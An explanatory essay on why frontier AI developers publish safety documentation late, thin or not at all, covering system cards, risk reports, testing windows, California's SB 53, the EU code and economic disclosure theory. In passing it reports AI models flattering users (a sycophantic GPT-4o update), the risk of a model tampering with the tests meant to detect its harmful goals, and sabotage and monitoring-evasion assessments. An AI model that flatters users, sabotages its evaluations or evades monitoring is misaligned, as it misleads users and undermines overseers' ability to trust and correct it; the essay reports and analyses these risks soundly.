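# Why AI developers publish safety documentation late, thin or not at all

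## What safety documentation is and how it falls short

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. When one of them releases a major model, governments, researchers and customers expect it to publish a document explaining how it tested the model, what dangers it found and what it did about them. Outsiders depend heavily on this account because few of them can run such tests before launch. Yet developers have often published these documents weeks after the model, or with too little in them to be much use, or not at all. People who follow the industry disagree about why, and the reason affects the remedy, since a company that is short of staff needs more time but a law may be necessary if the company is protecting itself.

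### System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

The system card is the document that accompanies a launch. It grew out of the model card, which the researcher Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, lists the usual contents of a model card: intended uses, performance measurements, descriptions of the training and evaluation data, and ethical caveats. System cards were originally broader, describing a whole product, often several models working together, and the setting in which people use it. Developers now use either name for a launch document.

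A full card can exceed 200 pages, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 does. The two are configurations of one model, with stricter and looser safeguards. The card covers the model's ability to help make weapons, automate AI research and break into computers, then its handling of harmful requests, its honesty, its attempts to get around monitoring and its apparent welfare. About forty pages are on capabilities such as coding and scientific reasoning. Some results are unflattering. For example, Anthropic found that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models had.

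A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards or duties when a model reaches them. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers systems that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For models at that level, Anthropic plans to maintain filters on dangerous exchanges, controls on who can be exempted from those filters, and security measures for the model itself.

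The framework largely determines what the system card will later cover. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped assessing its models before release for their power to persuade or manipulate people, and said it would handle that danger through its terms of service and by monitoring use. A reader who looks only at system cards could miss a change like this, since a developer has no particular reason to describe tests it no longer runs.

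Risk reports are a newer kind of document. They periodically assess the risk from all of a developer's models, on a schedule independent of launches. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, covering every model it offers to the public and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already reported on. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. An earlier, narrower version covered only sabotage by the model. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had become hard to be confident that a model had not reached the capability threshold for automating AI research, so it began writing separate sabotage reports to avoid relying on that judgement alone.

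The organisations that sent comments to NTIA named quite different audiences for safety documentation: prospective users, technical experts, regulators and the average person. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, told the agency that long cards were important but did not serve users or the people whom AI systems affect. Specialists do read the longest cards, but not always in full. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, writing in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, admitted to skipping parts of a 319-page card.

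### How a system card is made

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at various points in its training. Testers often have to work on a checkpoint that differs from the model the public will eventually use, and a result from an early checkpoint may no longer hold at launch. Anthropic states that the results in its September 2026 card come from final checkpoints unless it notes otherwise. Testers may also use a version with no safeguards, to see what the model could do for someone who got past them. Test results also depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do, because a half-hearted attempt will make a capable model look harmless.

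External evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models, also get access. Two of the best known are METR, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The time they have before release, called the testing window, varies a good deal between launches. For the September 2026 card, Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, gave outside testers versions of the model with and without training against harmful behaviour, and considered their input when deciding whether to launch.

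The next step is to write the document. Anthropic has set out its procedure for risk reports, and system cards probably go through a similar one. Subject experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and gaps in the evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, give final approval and then send the report to the board and to a separate trust that helps oversee the company.

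Lawyers and communications staff would normally read a document like this too, as they would any large company's public statement about its product. Anthropic's permitted grounds for redaction suggest what a legal reviewer looks for: confidentiality obligations, trade secrets, details that could help someone cause harm, and personal privacy. These grounds are all reasonable, but redactions made on any of them can remove information that an outside researcher needed.

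If everything goes to plan, the card appears when the model launches. But staff cannot report on the final checkpoint until it exists, and executives cannot approve a section until it is finished, so a delay in training or testing leaves less time for the card unless the company also postpones the launch. Even long cards show small signs of haste. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and corrected it the next day. It removed a quotation that had come from a different model and revised the findings of an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of that group's report. Neither error was serious, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the corrections, but one would expect such slips in a document finished close to a deadline.

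### Late, thin and skipped

A system card is late if the developer publishes it after the public can use the model. It is thin if it lacks the methods or results a reader needs to check its conclusion. Length doesn't determine whether a card is thin, although critics often use it as a rough proxy. A card is skipped if the developer never publishes it.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it its most capable model yet, but published the model card weeks later. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no card on 9 April. A Google spokesperson had told them a week earlier that the company had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". It came out later that month. If the spokesperson was right, the delay must have come from writing the card, approving it or deciding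 to publish it, rather than from testing the model. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had also released Deep Research, a tool that carries out online research, weeks before publishing its card.

It is harder to establish that documentation is too thin. Meta published a safety report when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, but critics faulted the report for its lack of length and detail, according to Nolan and Kahn. Developers had also left out details earlier. NTIA noted that Meta gave a percentage breakdown of the training data for its first LLaMA model by source, but described the data for LLaMA 2 only as a new mix from publicly available sources. OpenAI declined to disclose the size, hardware or training method of GPT-4. These earlier omissions concern how the companies built their models, so they are not direct evidence of missing danger tests. But they illustrate NTIA's point that a reader who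 finds a gap cannot tell whether the developer is hiding the information or does not know it.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a card. According to Goldman and Kahn, its stated reason was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The reason has some merit, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still fall short of the most capable systems. OpenAI advertised that human graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to those built by the older GPT-4o 80% of the time. However, the news site CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI had published safety reports for its earlier fine-tuned models. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, examined GPT-4.1 and found it three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such problems, but the result suggests that OpenAI would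 have had something to report in a card. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish.

### What developers promised and what the rules now require

In July 2023, leading developers including Google pledged at the White House to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Nolan and Kahn judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly fell within this pledge, but OpenAI could argue from the wording that GPT-4.1 did not.

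In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to be open with the public about how they carry out their safety evaluations, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing risk. They could withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or if it was commercially sensitive to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they were then to share the details with their home governments. Neither pledge set a publication date or a penalty.

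California has since set a legal deadline for publication in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The statute, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Developers that don't can face civil penalties. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

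SB 53 also leaves less room to dispute what counts as "frontier", because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Large developers still have some discretion, since each describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report.

Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the European Union's Code of Practice as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), requires developers who sign to approve their safety framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, and to complete a full risk assessment before it does. They must also give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on the model by launch, although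 a developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim version. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter far more demanding than current industry practice.

Both sets of rules address late documentation more directly than thin public documentation. California requires summaries without specifying how detailed they must be, and in Europe most of the detail goes to the regulator.

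### Four views and seven questions

One explanation for these failures is that the people who write system cards want to do it well, but their teams are small and they run out of time before launch. A more optimistic view is that thorough documentation earns enough trust to justify the effort, so a developer that skimps is misjudging its own interests. Others think disclosure hurts a developer more than it helps, because rivals, litigants and regulators can all use what it reveals, so saying little is rational. The most sceptical view is that nobody can rely on developers to report on themselves, however much time and money they have, because the company describing the dangers is also selling the model.

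These views overlap, and more than one could be true of the same company. They divide on seven questions:

- How much does shortened testing time explain?
- What can a rival learn from a system card?
- Is publishing legally riskier than staying silent?
- Do system cards promote the product more than they report its risks?
- Do capability thresholds encourage inconclusive findings?
- Do customers, governments and insurers reward good documentation?
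- Does a legal duty to publish overcome the incentives against it?

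## The view that launch deadlines and small teams are to blame

The most charitable explanation is that the people who write system cards run out of time. If so, accusing developers of bad faith won't improve their cards much, and requiring cards to cover more could make them worse.

### Why a launch is a bad time to write

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a detailed version of this argument in August 2025. He argued that AI companies are often in a great rush to release models, and that releases are already complicated. If a document must be ready before a release, there will be enormous pressure to finish it on time, even if its quality suffers. Safety researchers will also use their time inefficiently because they have to cram the work into a short period. A well-meant rule that adds a section to every system card may therefore produce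 a poor section and pull researchers away from more useful work.

Greenblatt also thinks most of the risk from AI probably comes from companies using their own models internally. By the public launch, staff have very likely been using the model already, and someone could already have stolen it. A document due at launch comes too late to warn anyone about that period. If all the safety work is due at launch, staff may also start to act as though a model is safe until then, and Greenblatt expects this to happen even to people who know better.

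Some models never launch, so a duty that applies only at launch doesn't cover them. Greenblatt considers this gap most serious if a company's internal models are far ahead of its public ones, for example by more than a year of progress at the 2025 rate.

Greenblatt concedes that launches are a convenient time to impose requirements, since developers already test models and publish cards then, and that a separate process may prove too hard to establish. The argument also mostly treats the rush as fixed, but companies choose their own launch dates and can postpone them. The people writing a document also have some bargaining power if it can delay a launch. Without that power, the document may come out late, as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Separating documents from launches therefore helps only if something else makes the company finish them.

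### What Anthropic has admitted about time pressure

Anthropic's own admissions are the best direct evidence that deadlines affect safety work. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". This is a concern because a model with harmful goals could tamper with the tests meant to detect those goals.

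Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous goals of this kind and had found no evidence of them in this one. The second reason is somewhat circular, since that finding may rest partly on tests the model had helped to repair. Anthropic also warned that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

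The admission is credible because companies don't usually volunteer such information. It shows that time pressure changed how Anthropic tested the model, but not that the company left anything out of the card, which was more than 200 pages long.

In the same card, Anthropic said it had already prepared a separate sabotage report and would release it "shortly after the launch". It published the public version on 10 February, within days of the launch. Since the analysis already existed, the short delay probably came from preparing a version for outsiders. Still, customers could use the model before the public could read Anthropic's fullest argument that the model was unlikely to commit sabotage.

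An older admission is harder to reconcile with Greenblatt's position. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and that the extra days had allowed better elicitation. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. The company then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter cycle had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of more comprehensive ones and better methods. This supports the claim that rushing makes the work worse, but the deadline came from a regular testing schedule and was unrelated to a launch.

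### How many people do the work

Developers rarely publish how many people test their models or write their system cards. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic names three teams that assess dangerous capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and the automation of AI research. It also names a fourth team that criticises their findings, but gives no headcount for any of the four.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) offers one small clue to team size, as it has four authors and two internal reviewers. Other people presumably ran many of the tests behind it, so six is a minimum. But the report covered one kind of danger, whereas a system card covers many, and large developers publish cards in quick succession. Anthropic dated three within two months in 2026, for Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May), Claude Sonnet 5 (30 June) and Claude Opus 5 (24 July). If the same few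 specialists contribute to each, they have little time to improve their methods in between.

Even less is known about smaller developers. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons takes much the same expertise at a company with a hundred employees as at one with several thousand, so smaller developers probably have a harder time in this respect. For similar reasons, Anthropic recommends sparing them unnecessary compliance work.

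However, a safety team can also be small because the company chose not to pay for a larger one. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's review of one of Anthropic's periodic reports, reports that Elon Musk said his company xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. This account is second-hand, and xAI may have had people doing the work under another name. If it is accurate, though, a lack of staff would be a poor excuse for thin safety documentation, since a company with the money to train frontier models can afford to hire people to document them.

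### Models that change between cards

Even a thorough card published on time can go out of date, because developers often continue to train a model after launch, and they adjust the instructions and filters around it. The name customers see may stay the same throughout.

OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-known example. On 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The GPT-4o system card dated from August 2024, and by OpenAI's count, the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024.

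OpenAI had not written a new card for the April update. Users had the release notes, an online log where the company briefly describes changes to ChatGPT. The entry mentioned better problem-solving and subtle changes to how the model responded. A log like this is quick to write and keeps up with the product, but a few lines about improvements can't replace test results.

A new card probably would not have helped much in this case. OpenAI said in May 2025 that its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead. A card written that week might well have reassured readers. OpenAI later promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, which would make the change log more like a short system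 card.

Developers can also keep amending the card itself. Anthropic (2026) did this for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after changing some of the safeguards, adding a note that certain concerns applied only to the earlier version. On 25 June it also corrected the card's summary, which had described the risk of misalignment (harmful behaviour arising from the model's own goals) as "low" when the body of the card had "very low". A dated list of corrections helps readers, but staff have to maintain it for every model still in use, and they are probably also working on the next launch.

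### Reports on a fixed schedule

Greenblatt would prefer to require disclosure every quarter or, failing that, within a set period after each release, such as a month. The next quarterly report would also cover any unreleased model that was clearly more capable than the public ones and that staff had been using for longer than an agreed period. Companies could hold back details for a few months to avoid revealing a forthcoming product.

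Anthropic has since adopted something similar for its risk reports, which come out every three to six months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, required each report to cover every public model available on the day of publication. The company relaxed this rule in July. Each report now describes the situation as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, partly so that staff don't have to add very recent changes at short notice.

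Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. The second is a finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automating research, than any model already analysed. In the second case, Anthropic has 30 days to publish.

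The first of these rules restores the launch deadline for the most significant models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has the same date, 7 April, as the model's system card. So the new schedule mainly eases the pressure on staff for less significant models.

Even so, the reports have revealed things that a system card probably would not have. The second one, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release and that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report also disclosed that for eleven months the company's filters against biological weapons had not covered the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse. A card about a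 single model has no obvious place for this kind of filter failure, and a model that never launches may not get a card. The blogger thezvi, who had been sceptical of periodic reports, changed his mind after reading the August report.

A fixed schedule also leaves room for outside criticism. METR (2026) reviewed one section of the February report and published its findings on 8 May, along with a second version that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make. Few companies would delay a launch by more than two months for such a review. Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, that no other frontier developer explained its decisions about internal and public models in such a structured way. They also pointed out that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

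Periodic reports can be rushed too. Before publishing its August report, Anthropic had one of its models review the draft, with access to internal documents and messages. One of the model's criticisms was that a section was more reassuring than the full record supported. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said two of them would have deserved a fuller response if there had been more time. Anthropic had little time left before its deadline, six months after the February report, but it had set that deadline itself.

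### Months of use before a report

The main objection to periodic reporting is that people may use a model for months before any report covers it. Suppose Anthropic releases a model the day after one report's coverage date. If it publishes that report 30 days later and the next one six months after that, the model will have been in use for about seven months before a report covers it. A public model would at least have a system card during that time. An internal model might have nothing unless Anthropic decided that it posed significantly greater risks. Even then, the 30-day limit runs from that decision, however long the model has been in use.

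The August 2026 report had a coverage date of 15 July, so it did not have to cover Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released nine days later. thezvi said that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now felt like "quite a while".

Greenblatt accepts that periodic reports may come after the risks they describe. Requiring a document before a company uses a model internally would prevent this, but it would make the rush worse, and companies would resist disclosing unreleased models. He argues that a safety assessment of one model is also evidence about the next, provided that progress is fairly slow and continuous and the company's safeguards are stronger than its current model requires. They should be strong enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next several months, ideally the next six. If they are, a late report does little harm because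 the protection is already in place.

Developers already reason this way. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) analysed Claude Opus 4 in detail, set out the conditions under which the analysis would also cover a later model, and found that Claude Opus 4.1 met them. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic compared Opus 5 with the older Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies, so the company expected it to be similarly safe.

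This saves a lot of work, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the later model. Three weeks after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic raised its general estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, mainly because of uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. It also raised its February rating, because the February report had overlooked the contractor platforms.

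The assumption that progress will be gradual looks weaker than it did in August 2025. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April, and thezvi judged the jump between them to be as large as several ordinary releases. Safeguards designed with a six-month margin could lose much of it in one such jump. Greenblatt suggests that developers report more often when progress is faster, but Anthropic's experience with testing every three months suggests that this would bring back much of the rush.

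## The view that thorough documentation earns trust and pays for itself

People who hold the optimistic view think that good safety documentation often brings in more than it costs. If it does, one would expect developers to hire extra staff or postpone the launch, since they decide how many people work on the documentation and how long they have.

### Why good documentation might win customers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent version of this argument in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They propose that independent experts with access to confidential information check developers' safety and security claims, which they think would speed up adoption. A bank that wants to use a frontier model currently has to judge the model's safety largely alone, and few banks have the specialists to do so. If every bank could rely on the same credible assessment, each would spend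 less on its own checks, and hesitant banks might buy sooner. If something later went wrong, the audit would also help a customer show that it had taken reasonable care.

Brundage and colleagues expect developers to gain as well, because a company that passed a rigorous audit would stand out when bidding for work from governments and regulated industries. Without audits, customers can't tell a careful developer from a careless rival that makes similar claims but spends much less on safety, so the careful developer earns nothing extra.

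Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) gave similar advice to the state's governor in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They argued that if companies disclose their safety measures and someone verifies them, any company that falls short of best practice will attract scrutiny, which will lead to a "race to the top". They also thought developers could disclose more with very little downside, because the industry's norms are still immature. For instance, a developer loses little by publishing what its competitors already know.

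Some history supports this view. Brundage and colleagues note that leaders of the American aviation industry championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aeroplanes would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. Manufacturers also pay Underwriters Laboratories to test consumer products, which makes sense if shoppers avoid products without a trusted certificate.

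The California report's tobacco example is less convincing as a business argument. Tobacco companies concealed what they knew about smoking, and in 1998 the four largest agreed to a settlement that cost an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues present this as a warning about the price of secrecy. But in 1954 the industry was already paying for public statements that cast doubt on the evidence, so it had more than forty years of sales before the settlement. An executive who expects to leave within five years might conclude that secrecy is profitable.

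A company's reputation can also depend on what other companies do. After the 2008 milk scandal in China, distrust spread to other producers and lasted for years. Brundage and colleagues use cases like this to argue that every developer should take part in auditing. The same cases weaken the commercial argument for a developer documenting its models thoroughly when others don't, since a rival's accident could still hurt its sales.

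Neither group thinks that publishing a card is enough. Brundage and colleagues say that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, partly because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Bommasani and colleagues also want outside verification. Their arguments therefore support independently checked cards much more than unchecked ones. Some contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, including METR and the AI Underwriting Company, which could expect more work if auditing spread. The case for a competitive advantage rests mostly on reasoning and evidence from other industries, rather than on evidence from AI sales.

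Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), who work for the software company Red Hat, make a more everyday argument for the cards themselves in *Blueprints of Trust*. If a card explains how accurate a system is and where it tends to fail, a customer can decide where a person needs to check the output. Customers can usually believe this kind of information, because a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product.

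### Why silence should look suspicious

Economists have a bolder argument, based on a process they call unravelling. In theory, buyers read silence as bad news, so nearly every seller ends up disclosing, even if most would rather not.

Suppose many developers each know the safety score of their own model. The scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay an amount equal to the score they expect. If nobody publishes a score, buyers expect 50 and pay every developer 50. The developer with a score of 100 loses the most, so it publishes and receives 100. The average score of the silent developers is now slightly lower, which gives the developer with 99 even more reason to publish, and the same reasoning then applies to each next-highest score.

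Once every developer above 50 has published, the rest have scores between 0 and 50, and buyers will pay them only 25. Developers with scores between 25 and 50 now do better by publishing too. The price of an undocumented model falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and after six such rounds it is below 1. In the end, only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that even a monopolist would face this pressure. His example was a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six, a buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Grossman also assumed that the seller and buyer would never deal again, so the result doesn't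 depend on the seller protecting its reputation. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved much the same for a salesman who can withhold data but can't misreport it.

In a market like this, a law against lying would be enough, and a duty to disclose would add nothing. But the result needs several conditions:

- Disclosing costs the seller next to nothing.
- Buyers can verify what the seller discloses, so lying doesn't pay.
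- Buyers know that the seller has the information.
- Buyers work out what silence implies and pay less because of it.

Grossman accepted that some information doesn't meet the first two conditions. A doctor can't easily explain a contribution to ulcer research to a patient, and nobody can easily verify a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. He suggested that such a seller could offer a warranty instead, since a full warranty costs more to a seller whose product is likely to fail. Warranties would be hard to apply to the worst dangers from AI. His main proof assumes that customers can't affect the chance of failure, but customers can misuse AI, and no developer could fully compensate the victims of a large catastrophe.

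### When buyers give silence the benefit of the doubt

Now suppose that buyers don't think about why a developer is silent and value every undocumented model at 50, the average for all models. Developers whose models score above 50 still publish, but the half below 50 stay silent because they earn more that way, even though publishing would cost them nothing. A developer whose model scores 10, for example, is paid as though it scored 50.

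Real buyers are probably a mixture. Let *n* be the share who naively value silence at 50, while the rest correctly estimate the average score of the silent developers. Suppose that a silent developer receives the average of what the two groups would pay. If every developer below some score *s* is silent, the sceptical buyers will pay *s*/2. A developer with a score of exactly *s* must do equally well either way, so:

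*s* = 50*n* + (1 − *n*)*s*/2, which gives *s* = 100*n*/(1 + *n*).

If half of the buyers are naive, a third of developers stay silent, and if a tenth are naive, about 9% do. So when only a few buyers are naive, most developers still disclose, but those with the worst scores can stay silent, and they are the ones a safety regulator would most like to hear from.

Staying silent can also benefit a developer when every buyer reasons correctly, if buyers don't know whether the developer has the information. Imagine that half of the developers never ran the test, that their models' true scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that buyers can't tell which developers these are. An undocumented model may then be a good one that nobody has tested. The average undocumented model would score about 41, so developers that ran the test and got a lower score will hide the result. Milgrom mentioned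 this kind of uncertainty as a promising extension of his model but did not explore it.

He showed that when buyers can absorb only part of the data, the seller reports the most favourable part. If there are ten test results and the buyer will read three, the seller shows the best three. A rational buyer will assume that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three, so the buyer isn't exactly misled, but still learns much less than from a full report. This is a problem for long system cards, because many customers will read only the summary.

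Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in the laboratory. In their game, a sender chose whether to reveal private information, and a receiver then had to act without knowing anything the sender withheld. The researchers also asked senders how they expected receivers to act, and asked receivers what they believed.

Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, so the unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average they predicted those responses accurately. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about missing information unless they got repeated feedback. This suggests that senders withheld bad news because they correctly expected receivers to be too trusting.

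A company choosing an AI model has more at stake than a participant in a laboratory game and can hire experts, but it gets worse feedback. Serious failures are rare, so a customer that uses an undocumented model for a year without trouble has learned little about what the developer might have left out. A column on VoxEU, a website where economists discuss policy, concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company doesn't disclose information. A government could start, at little expense, by keeping a public list of major AI models released without a system card.

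### How well system cards meet the conditions

Writing a system card is not free, since it at least takes the time of scarce specialists. The other conditions hold to varying degrees.

Outsiders can verify some of what is in a card. Anyone with access to a public model can test how it responds to harmful requests, as SplxAI did with GPT-4.1. It is much harder to check what a model can do without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most external evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. System cards often omitted details of the methods and sometimes did not name the evaluators. Readers who can't check a reassuring result have little reason to value it more than no result at all, so developers gain less by publishing it.

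Customers often know that a developer has the information. Google, for example, had said that it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so customers had reason to wonder about the results while there was no card. But this may not hold if a developer stops running a test, as OpenAI did with persuasion. A developer that expects a bad result may prefer not to test, so that it can truthfully say it doesn't know.

In practice, it is harder for customers to draw the right conclusion from missing information. When developers regularly publish late, a missing card on launch day may only mean that it is coming next month. Developers also offer innocent explanations, such as OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Cards also contain many results rather than a single score, often from tests that other developers don't run, so customers may not notice that one is missing. Sidhpurwala and colleagues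 warn that the lack of a standard structure will confuse customers comparing products.

The worked example also assumes buyers will pay for safety. A customer has good reason to care whether a model leaks its data or deletes its files. But much of a system card concerns dangers to the public, such as help with biological weapons, and each customer bears only a tiny share of that risk. Market pressure should do more to improve disclosures about reliability and security than disclosures about catastrophic risk, which is the main reason governments want system cards.

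When the conditions hold only in part, one would expect partial unravelling, in which the developers most confident in their safety work publish at length and others say less. The industry looks roughly like this, but differences in staffing could produce the same pattern, so thin documentation is only weak evidence that a developer is hiding a dangerous model.

### What a developer gains by writing findings down

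Documentation may also help the company that writes it, even if no customer reads it. Once a worrying result is in a document that executives must approve, it is harder for them to avoid deciding whether to fix the problem, accept it and explain why, or remove the result from the document.

Thorough documentation might have helped with OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. If staff had needed to record the expert testers' doubts in the system card before launch, someone would have had to explain why those doubts were acceptable. OpenAI might still have released the update, but the decision would have been more deliberate.

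The available evidence is mostly about outside review rather than documentation. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in the UK and the US found safety problems in models before release, and that developers then fixed them. They also suggest that a company expecting independent review may invest in better safeguards earlier. Outside reviewers are less prone to groupthink than an internal safety team and better able to resist pressure to sign off in time for a launch.

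Anthropic's risk reports are a small example of why a written record is useful. When the company found the gap in its filters on the contractor platforms, it had a published February rating to correct. Without that rating, it could more easily have repaired the filters and never reconsidered its earlier judgement.

Still, a private memo could provide much of this benefit, so the argument supports writing findings down more strongly than it supports publishing them. Publication makes it harder to forget a finding or quietly revise it. It may also make staff less candid if they expect journalists and rivals to read every sentence. Developers can limit this problem by writing a full internal report first and removing sensitive details for the public version, as Anthropic does with its risk reports.

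## The view that disclosure costs more than it returns

Some people think a developer with thin documentation has probably judged its own interests correctly, although the optimistic view implies the opposite. Economists use the term proprietary cost for what a company loses when others exploit what it publishes. If this cost is greater than what customers will pay for better documentation, a company does best to say little, even if its models are fairly safe.

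### Where the argument comes from

OpenAI made the argument prominent in March 2023, when it launched GPT-4 without explaining how it had built the model. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reasons.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company kept the details secret mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment" and it did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*). He expected safety to become an important reason later, as models became capable of more harm. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) suggested that OpenAI might also have feared copyright claims over its training data. When The Verge asked Sutskever whether the company could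 rule out pirated material in that data, he did not reply.

All of this was about how OpenAI built GPT-4. The same report included a long system card on dangers such as disinformation and cyberattacks, so in 2023 the company apparently thought it could describe a model's risks without helping its rivals much. The competitive argument therefore justifies a thin system card only if a fuller one would give rivals something they could use.

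Sutskever's safety argument applies more directly to some test results, because a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help others do the same. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose that developers publish their test methods and a general description of each hazard, but share the exact prompts and filter settings only with people they trust. This would keep the dangerous details from the public and still leave a fairly full card.

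### What companies say now

By 2026 the argument had broadened from protecting secrets to avoiding any burden that rivals didn't share. That February, Anthropic dropped a commitment that could have forced it to hold back a model. According to the online essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

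In October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz (2026) took the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow its development of more capable models only as part of an industry-wide effort, but would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did.

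Both statements are mainly about slowing down, which can lose a company its lead. Documentation is a much smaller sacrifice, and Anthropic has treated it differently. The policy that removed the commitment in February also required regular risk reports. So a developer might use Kaplan's reasoning to defend a thin card, but Anthropic hasn't.

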